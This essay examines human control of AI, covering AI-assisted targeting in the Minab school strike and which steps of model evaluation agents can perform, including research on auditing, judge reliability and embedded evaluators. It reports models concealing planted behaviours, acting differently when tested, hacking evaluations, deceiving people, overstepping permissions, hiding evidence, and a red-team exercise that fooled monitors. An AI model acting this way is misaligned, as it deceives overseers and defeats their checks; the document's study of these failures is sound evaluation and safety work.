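On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit an elementary school and a pharmacy in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed at least 157 people, most of them children, according to Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, though some other counts are higher. In early March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the United States was still investigating and that "we never target civilians" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By June the US had not officially admitted causing the deaths, though it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to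 *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

Reporters have offered several explanations from unpublished sources. In March, former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that human analysts were to blame. The school was inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that had probably been on a target list for years. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but analysts missed these changes or failed to update the database. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst did notice changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note, but the targeting staff never saw it because the systems weren't connected.

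Bloomberg's later investigation gave AI a larger role, reporting that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg's sources on the Pentagon's review blamed old intelligence, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI, according to Erfan's newsletter summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).

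These accounts may be more compatible than their headlines suggest. People could have left the wrong label in a database, software could have turned it into a recommendation, and a reviewer could have trusted the recommendation because it seemed to come from a capable system. But this is a guess, and better evidence has been slow to arrive. CNN's Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, months after the strike, commanders had not ordered a standard intelligence review that might explain it.

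David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a human made the final decision in the Minab case. He may well be right, but the Patriot crew also made the final decision in theirs. Whether a human decided matters less than what that person could have known at the time.

### Eighty-six seconds per target

If one person had to approve 1,000 targets in a day without sleeping, they would have about 86 seconds for each. Ten people splitting the targets equally would have about 14 minutes for each.

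The pace slowed after the first day. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That is an average of about 340 a day. The table shows the average time available for each target if approvers work in shifts around the clock and do nothing else.

| Pace | One approver | Ten approvers | Fifty approvers |
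|---|---|---|---|
| First day, 1,000 targets | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 38-day average, about 340 targets a day | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 3.5 hours |

To review 1,000 targets in a day, with one person spending an hour on each, an army would need 125 people working eight-hour shifts. If two people had to check each target separately, it would need 250.

A headquarters that strikes 1,000 targets a day with a handful of approvers can't review each one at length that day. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the intelligence, and that mistakes will follow.

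But we can't conclude from the arithmetic that anyone spent 86 seconds on a target in Iran, because the number of approvers isn't public and many targets were fixed sites that the military had listed long before the war. Such lists go through legal scrutiny, and reviewers would normally have looked at the targets again 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to Albergotti's sources. They were describing usual practice, however, and Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, concludes from press reports that nobody had sufficiently re-verified the old data on the school. Still, the relevant review time for a fixed site could be days or years rather than minutes.

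The count of targets struck also leaves out rejected proposals. If reviewers considered 3,000 proposals and rejected 2,000, they had less time for each one than the table suggests, but they were clearly doing more than approving whatever they were given.

What a reviewer looks at may matter more than how much time they have. Reading a one-page summary takes two minutes. Comparing this year's satellite image with one from ten years ago and searching the internet for the address might take half an hour. In the Minab case, that half-hour check would have had a good chance of finding the school. A reviewer who spent all day rereading the outdated file would probably still have approved the strike.

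### Do people do better without the software?

People also make terrible mistakes without AI. O'Connor cites Iran Air Flight 655, which the American warship *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. Investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Bode and Watts use the same disaster as an example of people failing alongside automated systems. Both descriptions can be true, because a ship can have automated air defences without anything we would now call AI.

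Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the error in Minab. A scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, and software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel might have detected the new walls. Under common practice, a reviewer who saw something odd would have asked for such a comparison, but it's unclear whether anyone did. Since the strike, US Central Command has tightened its procedures and begun using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*.

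The available accuracy figures are old. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were right 84 percent of the time, so they still erred in about one case in six. The software has improved since then. I find the case for using software to *check* targets convincing, but it doesn't justify having software also propose targets faster than people can examine them.

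A lower error rate can still produce more errors if the number of strikes rises. CSIS estimates that Maven allowed ten times as many strikes in a day as before. Suppose an army used to hit 100 targets a day and got four wrong. If software halves the error rate but the army now hits 1,000 targets a day, it gets twenty wrong. Whether the extra strikes were worth making is a separate question, and Feldstein thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

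Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors. In his view, the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result afterwards, whether a human or a machine made the decision.

### When approval is worth something

Bode and Watts list three conditions for an operator to have meaningful control: understanding how the system works and where it is weak, understanding the situation, and being able to scrutinise the machine's decisions instead of over-trusting it. They add that the operator should be able to abort the attack. The Patriot and Minab cases suggest a slightly more practical list of time, independent information, training and real authority to refuse. This evidence comes mainly from failures, so it shows what was missing more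 clearly than what would have been enough.

Extra time helps if the evidence can change while people wait. A few more seconds might have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was about to stop looking like a missile's. The Minab site had probably been on a list for years, but the extra time didn't help because nobody used it to look for new evidence.

Independent information seems to matter most. Suppose software is wrong about ten targets in every hundred. A reviewer with separate evidence might catch eight of those errors. A reviewer who sees only the software's own file might catch none, even though the process has the same number of signatures. A working link to headquarters would have given the Patriot crew separate evidence. For Minab, that evidence existed in the 2019 note and on the internet.

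Maven may make this harder. A Military Times article, reposted by the Argentine defence university UNDEF as *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, reports that it uses a language model to draft legal justifications for strikes. A reviewer who reads only the justification is checking the system's conclusion against the system's own argument. The Pentagon also lost another source of evidence in 2025, when it ended a programme that called for mapping civilians' locations in real time before an attack (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*).

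Operators have to practise recognising the machine's mistakes. The Patriot crew was fully trained, but only on generic threats. Its training did not cover threats specific to Iraq or how to spot false alarms. Practising only with real threats teaches people to agree with the display. Bode and Watts warn that even stringent training won't solve every problem, because some tasks are too fast or too complex for a person to supervise.

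Authority to refuse is the hardest condition to judge from outside. The Patriot crew's rules allowed them to fire but didn't require it. However, they had only a minute to decide, their doctrine was to fire early, and a symbol indicated that waiting might kill them. An analyst at a desk faces no such danger, but might face a commander who wants the next fifty targets by noon. Albergotti describes a worry that reviewers will give in to this kind of pressure and approve strikes they haven't had time to vet.

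An army could test whether human approvers have real authority by recording how often they refuse, what happens to them when they do, and how often they turn out to be right. If they accept all of 1,000 proposals, either the software made no mistakes or the approvers missed them, and the army can only find out which by checking the results.

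## Which steps of an AI evaluation can agents already carry out?

AI agents can already run the tests in an evaluation and grade most of the answers, and their grades typically match a person's on about 90% of answers. They can also write questions and search transcripts for cheating, but they make more mistakes at these tasks. There is hardly any evidence on whether they can choose what to test, confirm that a developer has supplied the right model, or write a finding that governments could rely on.

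No inspectorate has tested the whole sequence of evaluation steps, so the evidence is piecemeal. Much of it comes from researchers who used AI to grade their own experiments and then checked a sample of the grades by hand. Other researchers planted a problem in a model and had agents look for it.

### Choosing what to test

Under an agreement that limits a model's help with biological weapons, evaluators first have to decide what counts as help. It could mean answering exam questions, planning laboratory work or working out why a procedure failed, and a model may be good at one of these and poor at another. Evaluators also have to decide which version of the model to test, and when.

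The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic concluded that designing test scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom" and that no single team can explore them all. Agents could help by proposing far more scenarios than a human team would think of, but somebody would still have to decide which ones matter under the treaty.

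The timing of a test can matter as much as its subject. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Earlier that year, OpenAI's autonomous agents had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Apollo says that tests on a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

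The closest evidence on agents' judgment in evaluations is indirect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, studied the agents that four large companies were using internally in February and March. Its *Progress Report* (2026) found that the agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to verify. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment and at modelling adversaries. An evaluator who suspects a developer of hiding something needs both skills. Newer models have probably improved, but getting better at programming doesn't necessarily make an agent better at guessing where a developer would hide a violation.

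### Is it the declared model?

A developer could give inspectors a weaker model than the one it sells or uses internally. Software can compute a digital fingerprint of a model's files and compare it with the declared fingerprint, which requires no judgment. It is harder to prove that those files produced the test answers, or that the developer's own staff use the same files.

The studies of AI graders and auditing agents don't show whether an agent can find out which models a developer has, because the researchers chose the models and knew what they were testing. Human evaluators also depend on the developer for this information. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms under which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, works at OpenAI. Transluce gets privileged access to "a handful of OpenAI models", including at least one that only OpenAI uses. It may ask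 for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. An agent in Transluce's place could test those models faster, but it would know no more about which other models exist.

### Writing the tasks

Agents do fairly well at turning a known concern into test questions. Anthropic described three auditing agents in July 2025. One wrote tests for a behaviour that people had named in advance, and 88 percent of those tests could distinguish a model with that behaviour from an ordinary one. Later that year Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which a person describes a scenario in a few sentences. One model then plays the user and simulates the tools that the tested model can call, and another grades the resulting conversation. Anthropic used 111 of these descriptions to test 14 models.

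In both cases, people chose the concern to investigate. The agents saved them from writing hundreds of conversations but did not tell them which conversations an agreement required.

Agents can be useful for checking tasks as well as writing them, since both people and agents can write flawed ones. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) mentions that Transluce's transcript analysis tool, Docent, helped researchers find benchmarks with several unsolvable problems. Such problems favour the developer under an agreement that sets a maximum score, because they lower the model's score. If 20 of 100 tasks are impossible, a model that solves 60 percent of the rest scores only 48 and would pass under a limit of 50.

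### Drawing out the full ability

*Elicitation* is evaluators' term for getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by giving it better tools, more time, several attempts or extra training. A high score shows that a model can do a task, but a model may also score low on a task it can do if the elicitation was poor.

Agents seem well suited to trying hundreds of set-ups overnight. But nobody knows the most a model can do, so it is hard to tell how close an agent came to finding it. Researchers can partly get around this by planting something in the model and checking whether the agent finds it.

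*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an investigator agent on 56 language models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country, and did not disclose it when asked directly. The agent questioned the models with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to generate varied prompts for the model under investigation.

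Success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the models. Models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and more effective training against confessing made audits harder. This is a problem for an inspectorate because the developer controls the training, and a success rate measured on one kind of model may not hold for a model whose developer worked hard to hide something.

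Anthropic's earlier agents partly succeeded on an easier version of the task. One of them had many conversations with models that were following hidden instructions to behave oddly, and it uncovered seven of the ten planted behaviours. Both experiments concern how a model tends to behave, but a treaty limit on what a model can do would require a different experiment, using a model trained to conceal an ability that its makers had already measured.

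A tested model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. It could refuse less, cheat less or perform worse than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing how a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behaviour. Agents might make this problem worse if their questions are similar in style, or better if they can produce more realistic situations than human testers have time for. Scores alone won't reveal the problem, because a model that behaves well only in tests gets the same score as one that always behaves well.

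### Running the tests

Once the tasks and settings are fixed, running the evaluation takes little judgment, and software has done most of it for years. METR's progress report mentions Hawk, its platform for running evaluations at large scale in the cloud, which at least one government unit also uses.

In July 2025 the international network of government AI safety institutes held a joint exercise in testing AI agents. Singapore's institute led the tests for leaked information and fraud, and the British institute led the tests for cyber attacks. The aim was to improve testing methods rather than to rank models. The exercise is therefore a useful precedent for different countries running the same tests, but not for handing the evaluation itself to agents.

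The main risk at this step is that the tested model interferes, so an evaluation agent can launch 10,000 runs correctly and still collect false results. METR found that in some seemingly successful runs of long tasks, the tested agent had cheated, for example by hacking the evaluation. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended treating the software that records their actions as critical for security.

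### Grading

To grade thousands of answers, researchers usually give another AI model the question, the answer and instructions, and ask it for a verdict. They call this model a judge. The table shows how often judges' verdicts matched people's in four studies from 2026.

| Study | What the judge decided | Human check | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LongDS-Bench* | Whether an answer to a data analysis question was correct | 450 answers | 93% |
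| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Whether an agent had met single items on a checklist | 4,390 decisions | 90.5% |
| *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* | Whether a model had cheated, or had put its cheating into words | 240 comparisons | 88% |
| *BAITBENCH* | Whether an agent had taken a planted shortcut | 25 cases, mostly hard | 76% |

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), two human annotators gave the same label in 93 percent of cases, so the judges' average agreement with people, 88 percent, was not far below the human level. The judges agreed with people more often on whether a model had put its cheating into words (91 percent) than on whether it had actually cheated (80 percent).

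The direction of the errors can matter more than their number. For *LongDS-Bench* (2026), people graded 450 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had passed 22 answers that they marked wrong and failed 9 that they marked right, so it was too generous overall. If the same error rates held in an inspection, a model that scored 52 percent with the judge would score only about 49 percent with human graders. With a limit of 50 percent, the judge's score would indicate a breach that human graders would not find.

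An inspector who rereads 200 of 10,000 answers would find about 14 disagreements at that rate. That is enough to show that the judge makes mistakes, but not enough to settle whether a model that scored 52 has a true score above the limit of 50. A larger human sample would help for results near the limit, but would be unnecessary if the model scored 90.

Small errors also add up when a verdict depends on many judgments, so 90 percent agreement on single items doesn't imply 90 percent agreement on the result. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested whether agents notice and repair earlier mistakes. Each run had about 18 checklist items and passed only if it met all of them. At 90 percent agreement per item, with the judge's errors spread at random, only about one run in six would have every item graded as a person would grade it. The real share should be higher because errors probably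 cluster in difficult runs, and a wrong item doesn't always change the overall verdict.

Consistency is not enough reason to trust a judge. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) used a judge on tau2-bench, a test for customer-service agents. The judge agreed with its own earlier verdict 98.2 percent of the time but with the benchmark's built-in scoring only 56.2 percent of the time. Repeating the judge's work would not have revealed this conflict. Errors in the built-in scoring could explain part of it. The same paper describes a review of 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents, in which rule-based scoring reported fewer successes than human reviewers did.

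Adding a second AI judge does not reliably catch the first one's mistakes. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), judges from Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with each other on 93.6 percent of runs. People then labelled a small set of cases, chosen mostly because they were difficult. The two judges agreed on 23 of these cases, but the human labeller rejected their shared answer in 5. A sample like this exaggerates the error rate, but it shows that models from competing companies can make the same mistake. An inspectorate that treated agreement between two AI judges as independent confirmation would sometimes accept a wrong answer.

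Most of these judges could compare an answer with a known solution or a detailed checklist, which inspectors may not have. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* cites a study of agents' use of tools in which the judges' alignment fell 1.5 times faster without a reference answer. Nobody has a reference answer for a new forty-page laboratory plan. If experts write one for each task, the agent can do more of the grading, but the experts will already have done much of the thinking.

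Published agreement rates can also overstate how reliable the judge is. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports almost perfect agreement with people, even after allowing for chance, but it counts ambiguous cases as agreement. An inspectorate would most want a second opinion on those cases. However, some of the judges in these studies were already outdated by late 2026, and newer models may do better.

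### Reading transcripts

A transcript shows how a model succeeded or failed, which the score alone does not. The model may have solved a task by finding the answer file, or failed because a web page didn't load. People can't read 10,000 long transcripts, so agents save the most labour by reading them.

Researchers already use AI systems to review evaluation runs. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* describes a judge that examined code, outputs and data for PostTrainBench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, and raised 23 flags about misuse of test data across five agents. Another benchmark, PaperBench, uses a judge to search logs for forbidden web addresses and marks the runs that contain them for review. The UK AI Security Institute worked with Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, a tool for building scanners that search logs for events such as refusals.

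Agents are much better at finding a forbidden address than at noticing subtle faults. Mohammadi, cited in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, found that when an agent's final answer was correct, judges caught only 45 percent of the defects in the steps leading to it. Successful cheating is a case of this kind, because the agent gets the right answer in the wrong way.

False alarms are also a problem, to some degree, whenever cheating is rare. If the human labels in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* are correct, the judges found 86 percent of the cases they were looking for and wrongly flagged about 10 percent of the others. Those error rates were good enough in that sample because about half of the items were real cases. But if only 100 of 10,000 transcripts contained cheating, judges with the same error rates would catch 86 of them and raise almost 1,000 false alarms.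 At ten minutes per flag, a person would need more than four working weeks to separate the real cases from the false alarms, and 14 cases would still be missing. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the sample was small and the judges answered several different questions.

Software that looks for misbehaviour can itself be attacked. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the monitors that watch the company's own agents. Playing a hostile AI, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. They would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR thought that models of early 2026 still had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, which makes monitoring that reasoning likely to work. This is a strong reason for an inspectorate to insist on transcripts that include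 the model's raw reasoning. In October, staff from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which again found new vulnerabilities.

### Explaining anomalies

If a model scores 62 on Monday and 41 on Thursday, the developer may have changed the model, the judge may have misread a new answer format, a tool may have stopped working, or the model may have recognised the test. An evaluator has to find the cause before using either score.

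Agents can quickly run the obvious checks, such as repeating Monday's questions with Thursday's settings. There is less evidence that they can find a cause nobody suspected. The best figures come from another of Anthropic's 2025 agents, which investigated a model with a planted flaw. Working alone, it identified the root cause in 13 percent of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the rate rose to 42 percent. This gain is encouraging because an inspectorate could run many investigations, but a method that fails more than half the time can't show that a model has no hidden flaw. Those agents are also more than a year old, so the experiment is worth repeating with current models.

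Experts also find this step hard. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff had unusually deep access, but they reported that much of the important evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's researchers were uncertain too. In a case like this, there is no agreed human answer to compare an agent's explanation with.

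### Writing the finding

An agent can easily draft a report, but deciding how strong a conclusion the evidence supports is difficult. I have found no published test of how well agents do this.

In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but that they could not make these very robust. It based this on its own tests, company records, public incident reports and the absence of evidence it would have expected to see. It gave little weight to benchmarks that measure how models tend to behave. Someone else could have given those benchmarks more weight and written a different report from the same material.

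Checking a finding takes similar judgment. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on the risks of automated research, then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly but that the evidence needed more analysis in places. Researchers could test agents on reports like these by asking them to find the weaknesses that human reviewers found, but only a handful of reports have such reviews so far.

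### Evaluators inside the companies

The people now doing the most demanding evaluations work inside the companies whose models they assess. The terms they work under show what an outside evaluator can get from a developer without a treaty.

METR's risk report came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to non-public information. The companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, but they could redact non-public information about themselves. Any of them could also have left the pilot without the public knowing. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with companies.

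Anthropic went further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR staff have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

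Those redactions were extensive in METR's November assessment of AI-driven research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

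OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four outside organisations. The table shows what each does at OpenAI. Its sources are the organisations' own announcements and OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | Task and access | Limits and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months examine whether models covertly work against their developers, using selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
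| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and sets its own priorities within that run | The first phase covers only this run |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks, from early December, reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, with many past transcripts and raw reasoning | OpenAI may request redactions; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyses the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers; will also publish what it learns |

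OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics say the programme falls well short of that. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

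Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent a definite result.

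Better agents would not remove these limits. If a developer chooses which transcripts to hand over, an agent will miss the withheld ones just as a person would, however fast it reads. Evaluators also learn what to ask for by talking to staff. Von Arx argues for interviews because employees tell evaluators what they are missing, and nobody has shown that an agent can get a nervous engineer to confide in it.

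### Where the evidence supports delegation

The ratings below show how strong the evidence is that agents can do each step reliably when a developer might want to mislead them. They are judgments based on the studies above. At a step rated "weak", agents can still find problems, but nobody should trust them to report that there are none.

| Step | Evidence | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | Absent | Agents can propose scenarios, but no direct test of their choices |
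| Confirming the model | Absent | Experiments used models whose identity was known |
| Writing tasks | Fairly strong for a named concern | 88 percent of one agent's tests worked |
| Drawing out full ability | Weak | Planted behaviours, with results that varied with the training |
| Running fixed tests | Strong | Routine use at large scale, if the records are secure |
| Grading against a known answer | Strong, except near a limit | About 90 percent agreement or more with people |
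| Grading open-ended work | Weak | Lower agreement on cheating, and no reference answer |
| Reading transcripts | Strong for simple searches, weak for subtle defects | 45 percent of defects found when the final answer was right |
| Explaining anomalies | Weak | 13 to 42 percent success on one planted flaw |
| Writing the finding | Absent | No measured comparison with expert reports |

Simple experiments could fill some of the gaps. Researchers could secretly swap the model halfway through an evaluation and record how often agents notice, or give agents test results with a known flaw and see whether they still report a firm conclusion.

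## Which reasons for human control of weapons also apply to inspection?

The need for legal judgment applies most clearly to inspection, because somebody has to decide whether a test result shows a violation of the treaty. The concerns about responsibility and predictability apply in weaker forms. The concern about dignity hardly applies, because a test result doesn't kill anyone. A separate reason for involving people in inspection is that governments have to believe an accusation before they will act on it.

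### Dignity

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object even to weapons that never made a mistake. *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) argues that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged that particular use to be legitimate. Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), treats whether a machine could make such decisions well as a separate question from whether it should make them. Even if a machine could tell civilians from soldiers better than any human, he argues, it should only advise the soldier using it, who would then make the decision.

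Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, took up the argument in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. Heyns asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let autonomous weapons decide whom to kill, even if they obeyed the law and saved lives on average. On this view, a human has to make that decision and take moral responsibility for each death, including those of enemy soldiers. "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter", Heyns told the council, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*.

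Better technology can't answer the dignity objection. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) quotes the ICRC's distinction between objections that rest on the limits of technology and objections that would hold whatever machines could do, and dignity is one of the latter. But that makes it hard to argue about. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, legal scholars whom Asaro quotes, complain that the argument ends with a principle that people either accept or don't. Asaro replies that the law of war already contains the principle, because its rules presuppose that humans will interpret them. Even so, it is hard to see why killing people with a shell fired blind at a map reference is more respectful than killing them with an autonomous missile that selected them as targets.

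The dignity argument mostly doesn't apply to inspection, because scoring a model is not a decision to kill someone, and a company or a state doesn't have dignity in Heyns's sense. It still applies in a few cases, because Asaro extends it to automated arrests, searches and other decisions about people's rights. If an agent reads a developer's internal messages and reports that a named engineer hid a dangerous model, the engineer could go to prison, so a person should examine the evidence and hear the engineer's side before the inspectorate names anyone. And if a government wanted to bomb a data centre because of a finding, the dignity argument would apply to the bombing, whether people or agents had run the tests.

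### Responsibility

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that people can fairly be blamed for something only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. The manual for an ordinary machine describes what the machine will do, and so transfers control and responsibility from the manufacturer to the operator. This no longer works if the machine keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and one day strands an executive for half an hour, who misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control to be blamed fairly.

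Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about war. He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the designers or the commander for the machine's own choice, and nobody can punish a machine. Since a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it, he concludes that using such a weapon would be unethical. He also objects to simply declaring the officer responsible, because officers would then sometimes answer for actions "over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

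Sparrow's argument in *Killer Robots* is about machines that form their own beliefs and aims and act on them. He thought that ordinary fire-and-forget weapons raised no new ethical questions, and the Harpy would probably count as one of these. Evaluation agents are harder to classify, because they choose their own methods and often surprise the people who use them, but whether they have their own aims is debatable.

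There are several replies to Sparrow:

- Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would share out responsibility through the military chain of command.
- Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, points out that the duty to take precautions falls on everyone who plans or decides upon an attack. Jensen takes this to include senior commanders and the people who develop, review and approve the weapon.
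- Laura Dickinson, whom Jensen cites, recommends administrative inquiries and sanctions, which don't require proof of criminal intent.
- Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person could accept responsibility in advance by taking an office, and get social prestige in return.

An inspector's signature works much as Champagne and Tonkens propose, but whether it closes the responsibility gap depends on what the inspector did before signing. Suppose two inspectors each sign a report that wrongly accuses a developer. The first was supposed to reread 200 answers the agent had graded but read none, so it's fair to blame that inspector. The second reread all 200 carefully, but the agent had misgraded a rare kind of answer that didn't turn up in the sample. By Matthias's standard, the second inspector had no control over the mistake,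 so the signature only determines who gets the blame.

Inspectors could close the gap by checking every answer, but then they wouldn't need the agents. Matthias makes the same point about a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Nobody would need the program if an expert were available to verify each diagnosis.

The responsibility gap probably matters less in inspection than in war, however. Sparrow wants someone to answer for each death partly because the relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. A falsely accused developer mainly needs an explanation, a correction and perhaps compensation, and the inspectorate can provide these as an institution. Matthias observes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society often spreads the cost through taxes or insurance. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further and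 argues that a responsibility gap is not necessarily a problem.

I would still require the signature, as long as it records which checks the inspector made, because it is fair to hold the inspector responsible for those. For weapons, Heyns similarly suggested assigning responsibility in advance, recording every lethal use and reviewing all the recordings. An inspectorate could do this more easily than an army, since the transcripts of its tests would exist anyway.

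### Legal judgment

According to Heyns, a machine can do a line umpire's job because the job only requires observing where the ball landed. Court cases, by contrast, require value judgments with far-reaching consequences, and people don't leave those to machines.

Proportionality resembles the court case, partly because the value of a target can change from one week of a war to the next. Lawyers explain the rule with phrases like "common sense" and "reasonable military commander". Asaro concludes that the law requires people to think about the lives they may take and does not prescribe a calculation, so a machine would not satisfy it just by reaching the right answer.

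Jensen, an American law professor, disagrees. Jensen reads the rules on precautions as requiring an analysis without specifying who or what must carry it out, and argues that the standard should be the "best application possible" rather than the best that humans can manage. Jensen cites another lawyer, Masahiro Kurosaki, who regards the law's focus on human decisions as a product of its history. Jensen leaves open the technical question of whether machines can apply proportionality well enough.

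Asaro also made the technical argument that no known system could weigh contradictory interpretations of a law and learn from them. This point is weaker now, because current language models can produce several readings of a rule and an argument for each. The moral claim about who ought to decide is unaffected, because it does not depend on what machines can do.

Comparing a score of 62 with a limit of 50 is work for a line umpire. Making the compliance determination is not, because it might depend on questions like these:

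- The agreement exempts research models, and the developer has given its model to 3,000 outside "research partners". Is it still a research model?
- The agents got the score of 62 only after a week of extra training. Does the limit apply to the model as the developer sells it, or to what a skilled user could turn it into?
- The developer discovered the problem itself, reported it and withdrew the model the same day. Did the state breach the agreement?

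All of these call for judgment in Asaro's sense, because reasonable lawyers could disagree about them. They are still easier to judge than proportionality, because nobody has to compare civilian lives with a military gain. Governments do have to make a similar comparison when they choose a response, such as when they decide whether a small breach justifies cutting a country off from advanced chips.

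The drafters of an agreement could make some of these judgments in advance. If they defined a research model as one with fewer than 100 users, an agent could apply the exemption by counting users. The people who prepare a Harpy for launch do something similar when they decide that every enemy radar is a lawful target. The disadvantage is that a developer could stay exempt by stopping at 99 users, whatever it did with the model.

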